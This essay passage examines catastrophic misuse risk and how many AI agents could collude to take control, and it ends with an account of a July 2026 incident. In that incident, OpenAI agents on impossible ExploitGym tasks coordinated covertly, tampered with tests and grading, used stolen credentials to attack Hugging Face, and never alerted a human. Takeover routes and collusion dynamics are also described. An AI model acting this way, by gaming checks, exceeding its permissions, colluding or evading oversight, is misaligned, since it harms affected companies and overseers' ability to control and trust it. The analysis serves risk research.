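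His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them too.

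Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation, a smaller disaster than an existential catastrophe. He defines this as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He mentions a separate version for existential catastrophes but doesn't build his argument on it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance as the remedy.

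### Mirror life

Bostrom's pathogen is imaginary, but biologists have since described an organism that might come close to it. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would be an organism, most plausibly a bacterium, in which both were reversed. No such organism exists, and in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating one.

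Scientists quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) wrote that mirror bacteria would likely evade many immune defences, along with the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of these scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field until their analysis of the risks changed their minds. Their warning is more credible because it went against their own research ambitions.

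Such an organism could overcome the main obstacle that RAND found. An isolated community can keep strangers out to protect itself from a disease that passes from person to person. That might not work against a bacterium that spread through the environment and also killed crops and livestock.

All of this is very uncertain. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* gives notes from an expert meeting that the British government convened in January 2025, including a remark that people won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life comes into being. The news site KZ24 reports, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), that British scientific advisers thought the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction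 to the subject, acknowledges many uncertainties but still concludes that direct experiments are best avoided.

A lone attacker could not make a mirror bacterium now either. In 2024 the scientists thought it would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances. At a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, James Smith, deputy director of a fund set up to discuss the problem, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. A well-funded laboratory would almost certainly be the first to succeed. Individuals would become a danger later, if the methods became cheap and widely known. A group of researchers write in Think Global Health that it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor at that point. The Straits Times reports that progress in AI and synthetic biology is bringing that point closer. Mirror life is a reason to doubt that the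 harm one person can do has a permanent limit, but it adds little to the risk from the AI models of 2026.

### The arithmetic of many attackers

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) offers a simple model of how long civilisation would last if the means of destroying it became widely available. Sotos was interested in how long any civilisation in the galaxy might survive after developing biotechnology, which affects how many there are for us to hear from.

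The model has two parameters: E, the number of people who have the means to end technical civilisation, and P, the chance that any one of them uses those means in a given year. The chance of getting through a year is (1 − P)^E, and the average lifetime of a civilisation is about 1/(E × P) years. Sotos used about 180,000 scientific authors as a rough stand-in for E. If one in a million of them used the means each year, civilisation would last between five and six years on average, and if one in a billion did, it would last about 5,600 years. The thousandfold difference between these results comes from the two values of P, which are both invented.

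Sotos assumes that every attempt works. He also counts the end of technical civilisation, which survivors might rebuild, rather than extinction. Estimating existential risk requires a third number, the share of attempts that cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The yearly risk is then roughly the number of people with the means, times the share of them who try each year, times this third number.

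The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Each row assumes that one in a million of the people with the means tries each year.

| People with the means | Tries that succeed | Risk per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | about 0.01% |

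In the first row, somebody makes an attempt about once a year, and humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving a century is therefore 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. With ten million people, there are about ten attempts a year, and the chance of surviving the century falls to about 37%. In the last row, somebody again makes about one attempt a year, but the risk is far lower than in the first row.

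Someone who believes the first row would consider individual misuse a serious threat to humanity's survival, and someone who believes the third could reasonably worry about other things. The two might still agree on how many people have the means and how many of those are murderous. Those numbers are hard to estimate, but counts of trained biologists and records of past plots provide some evidence. Nobody could have measured the success rate, because no attempt has ever succeeded.

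A record of failures doesn't settle the question either. If 30 serious attempts had all failed, the success rate could still be nearly 10%, because at 10% there would be about a 4% chance of 30 failures in a row. We would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, and about three million to be equally confident that it was below one in a million. Those attempts would also have to be comparable to the ones we are worried about, and attempts made before capable AI existed are not.

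Analyses like RAND's can stand in for a measurement, but they are sometimes wrong about physical limits. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Radioactive fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists were expert physicists who had designed the bomb themselves, and its yield was much easier to predict than how a new pathogen would behave among eight billion people.

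The numbers would also change over time. AI could give more people the means by teaching them, although the 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no significant effect of that kind. It could also raise the success rate by correcting their mistakes. Better vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on dangerous materials would lower the success rate. Even a high yearly risk adds up to a modest total if it lasts ten years and then falls to almost nothing. In the first row, ten years of risk would come to about 1%.

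### Who would want to, and how they have done

Very few people want everyone dead. Most murderers have particular victims in mind. Terrorist groups with political aims generally want their supporters to survive and live under a different government, and an uncontrollable plague would kill those supporters too. Extortionists need living victims who can pay.

But Aum Shinrikyo did hope to bring about the end of the world. Bostrom notes that both Aum and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would likely have used them. Al-Qaeda's aims were political, so it fits better among those willing to kill on a huge scale than among those who want extinction.

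The distinction matters if only someone who intends extinction can cause it. The Sociable reports that the RAND researchers found extinction implausible in all three of their scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it. If they are right, the group of people who might cause extinction is very small. The most likely exception is a self-spreading organism, because someone who meant to attack one country could release something that spreads beyond it.

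The risk depends on how many people are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. The estimate cited earlier is that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. If one person in a million wanted to kill everyone, and the rate were the same among scientists, we would expect 0.03 such people in that group, so probably none. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability, we would expect 30. The one-in-a-million figure is again invented, but the calculation shows how AI could greatly increase the risk without making anyone more malicious. It may also understate the change. Years of supervised study, among colleagues who might notice something wrong, probably deter or expose some dangerous people. People who learned from an AI tutor at home would not go through that screening.

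The astronomer Ćirković, who has replied to Bostrom, proposes using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He also proposes mapping dangerous technologies in advance. Deradicalisation would be most useful against organised movements, and would probably do less about an isolated person whom nobody had identified.

People who have tried biological attacks have mostly failed. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) reports that the median number of deaths is zero in the attacks by individuals and non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events. The list leaves out people whom the police caught before they released anything, so the true success rate is probably even lower. Alexander adds that most classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, don't scale.

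This is evidence that biological attacks are difficult, and anyone who expects an AI-assisted attacker to succeed easily has to explain why so many unassisted attackers achieved nothing. But a median is a poor guide to the worst case. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed a billion people, the median would be zero deaths and the average would be a million. The record also comes almost entirely from people without AI, and AI might make incompetent attackers more capable.

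### Would there be a warning?

Alexander thinks the danger from individuals will become obvious before it becomes existential. People resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, he writes, but react strongly once it has, as they did after 9/11 and COVID-19. Campaigning for restrictions beforehand uses up a lot of political goodwill and usually fails. He concludes that people who worry about AI should campaign in advance only against dangers whose first warning would come too late.

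He considers AI takeover such a danger. An AI system planning to seize power would try not to alarm anyone until it was sure of winning, as Japan did before attacking Pearl Harbor. Japan misjudged its chances, but a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would not. Preparing a defence could also take years of research, so people would have to start before the AI revealed itself.

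Misuse is different because many people would be doing it, and none of them could make the others wait. Alexander expects that criminals with unrestricted models would cause billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and that governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same sequence with biological attacks. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax attack by mail will kill two people instead of one. Governments would then panic and ban dangerous open-weight models. He considers it implausible that attackers could wipe out whole towns every week while the government did nothing.

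The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. That interval covers about nine doublings, so it would last three years if attackers' effectiveness doubled every four months. With one serious attempt every five years on average, there would be a 55% chance of no attempt in those three years, and so no warning. With one attempt a year, that chance would fall to 5%. These rates are invented too, but they show that his argument works only if attacks become fairly frequent.

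Alexander accepts that this is a risk. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks that hacking alone would probably get people's attention in any case. The first point is plausible, since people who would have given up for lack of skill might now try. In 2026 Anthropic blocked suspected attempts to use pathogens as weapons, which is slight evidence for it. The second point is less convincing, because a wave of hacking might well lead to rules about hacking but not about biology, where defences take years to build.

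Anthrax letters kill roughly in proportion to how many an attacker sends, but the harm from a contagious disease can jump when the disease becomes slightly more transmissible. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out after about ten cases. If each infects 1.1, it can keep growing until people change their behaviour or enough of them become immune. A modest improvement in the attacker's work could therefore turn a small outbreak that nobody recognised as an attack into a pandemic, with no intermediate disaster to serve as a warning.

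In the simple model above, the chance that the first attack is the large one equals the success rate. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there will usually be hundreds of failures first, and police, governments and AI companies could learn from each. If one in two succeeds, half the time there will be no failure first. So Alexander's argument works well against the second row of the table, where ten million people with a poor chance of success make ten attempts a year, because governments and others would respond before that had gone on for decades. The argument is weak against the possibility that most threatens humanity, Bostrom's five-person team with a pathogen that needs only one release, because that attack is the least likely to come after a warning.

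Even a clear warning helps only if people can still act on it. A government could forbid companies to publish stronger models, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so the ban would have to take effect before anyone released a model capable of helping with the larger attack. Alexander takes some comfort that people with an open-weight model, unlike a leading AI company, can't develop it into something much better. That is broadly right, although OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss did improve its performance in biology. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI at all, which could be difficult if he had run the model on a home computer and then destroyed it.

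The other half of the comparison, that a planning AI would give no warning, is no more certain. Alexander assumes a system clever enough to know when it is ready. Weaker systems would come first, and some might act too early, perhaps because their developers were about to replace them. Alexander himself cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, as a disaster that people reacted to, and those models were not superintelligent. It would also be harder for a system to hide its preparations if it depended on the silence of other AI systems, any of which might expose the plan.

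## How could AI systems acting together take control from people?

A single AI agent that set out to take control of the world would be in much the same position as a lone human attacker. Billions of people could resist it, and it would need some of them to keep its computers and power stations running. People who worry about AI systems acting together think that numbers could solve both problems. Their argument has five premises:

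1. Many capable AI agents are at work in the economy.
2. Enough of them share an aim that conflicts with what people want.
3. They can communicate, or can predict one another well enough to act together.
4. People don't notice, or can't respond in time.
5. Together, the agents have the means to take control and keep it.

Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion, because all five have to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. These figures are invented, and judging each premise in isolation would be a poor way to choose them, because the truth of one can make another more likely. For example, if AI agents already ran most banks and power grids, people would find it much harder to switch them off, so the fifth premise is more plausible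 if the first is true.

### How many agents could there be?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, but some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, gives the best-known estimate of how many AI systems there could be. It relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky imagined that around 2036 a developer trains a model that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely. He assumed that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 /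 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each on hardware it already had.

That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

The estimate depends on its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and chose values that imply such a model would arrive fairly soon. He notes that her central assumptions would give a later date and more copies. In either case, the estimate measures only how much labour would be available, and the developer would at first decide how to use it.

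Karnofsky's copies are each about as capable as a person, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a world in which no single agent is that capable. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it might first arise from a group of weaker agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first receives the request, sends a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them, then puts the results together.

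They expect such groups to form because specialised agents are cheaper. A business that needs an agent to read invoices has little reason to pay for the most capable model. Shared technical standards already let agents from different companies pass work to one another, and a group of agents could hire people for physical tasks.

A patchwork of AI systems could become generally capable without anyone noticing. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a patchwork might have no single developer or release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that tests of single agents can't predict collusion or a chain of failures across many agents.

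Groups of weaker agents may not get there first, however. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not reliably handle software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR put the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A capable patchwork also needn't be hostile. Thousands of firms together build aircraft that no one person could build, without any shared plan to seize power. Tomašev and colleagues note that a group can develop aims that none of its members has, but someone who believes in patchwork AGI still has to argue separately for the second premise.

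### Copies of one model

People who want to seize power have to find one another, talk in secret and decide whom to trust. Copies of one model could skip much of this, because their shared parameters and training tend to make them respond alike. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Copies should be far better at coordinating this way, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

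Copies that can communicate have further advantages. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one agent could in principle coordinate all the others directly. A human organisation of the same size would need layers of managers.

Copies of a model would also share any misaligned aim that their training had produced. They would share good behaviour too, so 300 million copies of a model that reliably does what people want would be no threat. The second premise therefore depends on how often training produces harmful aims, and on whether those aims persist outside the tests that reveal them.

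Identical parameters also don't guarantee identical actions. A copy that writes code and a copy that checks it for sabotage have different instructions and see different information, and a model's output usually varies somewhat by chance. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 99.9% chance of going along with a plot, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one refused. The plot might fail if that copy alerted somebody who believed it, but its refusal would make little difference if the others could succeed without it.

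### Useful and harmful cooperation

Most coordination among AI systems is useful. Coding agents that divide up a program have to agree on how the parts fit together, and two delivery robots that meet in a corridor have to agree on which one moves. Hammond and colleagues therefore sort failures by what the agents are trying to do and what people want from them:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the two robots keep blocking each other.
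- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two armies' agents escalate a dispute that neither side wanted.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing agents keep prices high.

They also list seven conditions that can produce these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new security weaknesses. For example, if customers kept choosing the agents that won them the most money, the market might come to favour ruthless agents without anyone asking for that.

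*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion, which arise because AI agents gain from them. Better communication might even make collusion easier.

People wouldn't necessarily be safe even if AI systems never cooperated. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) argues that a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems, or between groups of humans and AIs, is itself an existential risk. Making each system loyal to its owner wouldn't remove that risk, because loyal systems can still fight on behalf of owners who disagree.

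### When does a secret deal hold?

Agents with different aims need a reason to keep a deal. For example, two AI systems from rival companies might check each other's work. Both do better if neither reports the other's faults than if both do, but each does best if it alone reports. This gives each an incentive to report if they will meet only once, but if they expect to meet many times, a system that reports today loses the benefit of the other's silence later.

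Game theory gives a standard condition for when the deal will hold. It uses three payoffs:

- T, the temptation, is what an agent gets in a round when it breaks the deal and the other keeps it.
- R, the reward, is what each agent gets when both keep the deal.
- P, the punishment, is what each agent gets when both break it.

T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is close to 1 for patient agents who expect to meet again, and lower for agents who are impatient or might not meet again.

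Suppose that one betrayal ends the deal for good. An agent that always keeps it gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, keeping and breaking the deal are both worth 6. At 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it 14, so the deal holds. At 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 and breaking it 5.25, so the deal collapses.

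An overseer could use this to break up collusion. If the operator had a 60% chance of replacing the agents after each round, δ could be no higher than 0.4, and the deal would fail. The overseer could also reward an agent for exposing its partner. If that raised T from 5 to 9, the threshold for δ would rise to 0.75.

Competition authorities can spare a company from fines if it reveals a cartel it belongs to. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined the other members. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe this case in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* and propose a similar rule for AI agents, in which the first to report a secret arrangement would escape the penalty.

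The model fits pricing programs well, because they interact repeatedly and can see each other's prices. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which such programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. In another simulation, a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated the effect.

It fits many other AI systems less well. An agent that remembers nothing from one task to the next can't punish a partner for an earlier betrayal. Penalties are also harder to enforce against a system that its developer can copy or slightly alter. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces a penalised "Model A" with an almost identical "Model A.1".

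Copies of one AI model may not face a prisoner's dilemma at all. If two copies always make the same choice, they can only both keep the deal and get R, or both break it and get P. Because R is larger than P, they would keep the deal even if they cared nothing about the future. Copies that share an aim might not be tempted to break it, since a gain for one would also serve the other's aim.

A takeover may also be the last round, so an AI system that could seize everything by betraying its partners would face no later punishment. Its partners could foresee this and might refuse to help it get that far. AI systems with different aims would therefore need some way to make their deal binding.

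### Can developers prevent collusion?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers can arrange AI systems so that collusion among them is very difficult, even if the systems are superintelligent and nobody trusts any of them individually. He repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he lists the conditions that make the difference. In slightly different words, they are:

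| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one refuses | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

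Suppose a government wants a plan for a vaccine factory. In Drexler's arrangement, several AI systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in stages, and other systems would monitor the work. He thinks developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and independent critics also produce better plans.

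The arrangement depends on the critics being independent. If ten critics each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a dangerous plan, all ten would miss it or stay silent only about 11% of the time. If they were copies that always responded alike, that figure would be 80%, the same as for a single critic.

Current practice falls short of this ideal. Having its own models oversee each other is convenient for a developer but reduces diversity. Drexler's argument is also strongest for systems that answer separate questions. Agents that work for weeks, remember what they did and send one another messages meet more of the conditions in the table's middle column.

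Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, argues that people can't rely on AI systems to keep each other in check. In *AGI Ruin* he considers 20 superintelligent systems with different aims and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He thinks they could reason reliably about one another's code, and so tell whether a promise was sincere. People couldn't do this, so they couldn't take part in the systems' agreements.

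AI systems with different aims could still make such a deal. Suppose two systems each value control of the whole world at 1 and control of part of it in proportion. If each reports the other to the authorities, people stay in charge and both systems get nothing. If they cooperate and divide the world equally, each gets 0.5. They would refuse only if their aims were so directly opposed that each would rather get nothing than see the other get half. Developers might try to build systems with such opposed aims, but they can't yet specify a model's aims that precisely.

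In a comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a reader compares humanity to a developing country whose leader tries to play two rival industrial powers off against each other. The leader fails because the powers understand each other better than he understands either. Historical cases differ. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in the late eighteenth century despite being rivals. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to both Britain and France but stayed independent between their colonies.

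Whether AI systems could take control together may depend on who can inspect them. AI companies guard their models' parameters from competitors, so one company's AI can't easily inspect another's. But each company can examine its own model's internal workings and test it thousands of times. For now, people are probably better able to check a model's promises than a rival AI is. They could lose that advantage if AI systems became much better than people at analysing AI, or stole each other's parameters.

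Yudkowsky gives a good reason why very capable systems would want to bargain with one another, but he doesn't show that they could make a bargain binding before anyone noticed. Drexler shows how developers could make collusion difficult, though not that every developer would do so. Drexler's argument is more useful for the systems of the next few years, which people can still arrange and inspect. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to rely on the same arrangement once the systems understand it better than their designers do.

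### The bargain in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how rival systems might make a bargain binding. The American AI Agent-5 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 have different aims, and neither serves its own government. After encouraging an arms race, they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The successor serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims, though both governments believe it will serve their nations. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

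The successor solves the problem of the last round because neither AI can betray the other once it has replaced them both. The two sides phase in the successor, so an AI that broke the deal halfway through would have to fight the successor already running on part of its own country's hardware. International inspectors check that the replacement happens, and so unknowingly help to enforce the AIs' bargain.

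In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds this cooperation implausible because Agent-5 is much more powerful than its rival and the negotiations would be difficult. A much stronger system might prefer to wait until it could win outright, but it might still accept a deal if war would destroy the hardware it wanted to control.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario whose author worked with the same team, has a different ending. Two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they negotiate with a third AI that is loyal to the United States. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for 75% of the rest of the universe, and the White House accepts. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses most of what it might have had, which some people would call an existential catastrophe.

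The two scenarios start from similar assumptions, but one ends in human extinction and the other in a negotiated settlement. They show that a bargain between rival AIs is conceivable, and that people might get a share if an AI on their side had something to bargain with, but they aren't evidence that either outcome is likely.

### Would people notice and stop it?

In *AI 2027*, an older model alerts people that Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, appears to be sabotaging safety research. The committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is ambiguous and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The fourth premise can therefore be true even if the monitoring works.

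Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, such as individual AI systems caught stealing or lying, but doubts that people would stop using AI because of them. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, then join in quickly once they see that enough others will. AI systems waiting for such a moment would behave well in the meantime, and people would give them more responsibility.

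Like Alexander's, this argument is weaker for systems that misjudge their chances and act too early. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people noticed within days.

One objection to the fifth premise is that people could switch off the computers. Karnofsky replies that the agents would first look for hardware that people couldn't or wouldn't switch off. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them. They could also exploit security flaws to hide on a company's own machines while appearing to do their normal work. From this hardware they could make money, design weapons and break into other systems, until governments hesitated to attack them. If they already operated military drones, they could defend a place of their own much sooner.

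Each of these steps gives people a chance to catch the AI systems. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, and a bank might ask where the money came from. Karnofsky gives little detail about how the agents would coordinate, saying only that they could, for example, open email accounts and write to one another. Drexler's limits on communication would target this coordination, but they wouldn't stop copies from coordinating if they could predict one another's behaviour without exchanging messages.

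A takeover would be easier in one respect than the extinction scenarios that RAND studied, because AI systems could still rely on people after taking control. They could keep engineers repairing power lines and making chips for as long as necessary.

A takeover by one system also wouldn't require rival systems to cooperate. Karnofsky considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs, leaving a huge amount of computing power for other uses. A single AI that escaped could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and recruit some human allies to rent more servers. The copies would only have to cooperate with each other. Drexler's independent critics might prevent the escape, but they would be much less useful afterwards because the copies would be running on machines the critics weren't monitoring.

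## Have AI systems coordinated without permission?

AI systems have coordinated without permission on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account, written by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control. It is based on the agents' messages and on transcripts that include their chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself before it acts.

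### Tasks that nobody could complete

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tests called ExploitGym. Each test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tests at once, many of them for several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although for these tests OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

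ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. This was unintended, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. An agent with an impossible task and days of computing time could either give up or look for a way to cheat. Some of the agents that looked for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents on an internal system they all shared, and one left a message there asking for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 notes, some more cryptic than others.

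OpenAI had already removed one such message board by accident. Its agents had been improvising these boards in training since May, and in early July their traffic overloaded the shared system. OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had built new boards.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Instead of simply submitting it, they spent most of the next four days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not set up. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject illegitimately obtained flags. Any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

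### Division of labour

About ten hours after the main board started, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer began assigning other agents to three projects: replacing the test programs with easier ones, tampering with the transcripts, and tampering with the grading.

While it was active, this coordinator sent roughly 10% of assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became more active, so removing it would probably not have stopped the group.

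The agents also developed rules for working together. One agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. The rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

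Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But it never found a general way to pass the impossible tasks, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

This fits the argument that copies of one model can cooperate without building up trust. The agents often understood each other's terse messages immediately. They mostly shared discoveries freely, and the investigators saw very few explicit trades and no obvious free-riding. The incident is much weaker evidence about models with different training, since both models came from OpenAI and nearly all the agents were copies of one of them.

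### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own result. For example, grading took place after an agent had finished and shut down, so to learn how grading worked, an agent had to leave behind a program that would report to the board during it. If the program malfunctioned, the agent could fail its task, and even if it worked, only the other agents would benefit.

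The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing time left and persuade them to take such risks. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing left to lose and that the information would save "hundreds". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that volunteered to test a way of resetting its system never came back, and the others warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

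Many of these agents believed that seeing the calculated flag had already disqualified them, so they had little to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain three passes on average and lose 0.02. An agent that cared only about its own result would still refuse. The agents that accepted therefore gave some weight to the group's success, which they often mentioned in their chains of thought. But the agent that had first proposed the reporting program deleted its own shortly before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too high.

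A few agents set ethical limits on what they would do. One decided not to take part in the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that another agent was uploading malicious files. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed.

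None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. The one agent that declined to join the attack warned nobody, and the attack went ahead without it. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to report what they had seen, though they didn't look for one. Developers could provide a way to report, but so few agents considered alerting a human that most probably would not have used it.

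### The attack and the motive for it

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The following morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own programs there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours took part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

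The agents could already calculate the answers. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60% mainly wanted to understand how it worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The motives of 21 included helping the other agents.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote in its chain of thought: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so other agents might have treated assignments from the board as legitimate instructions.

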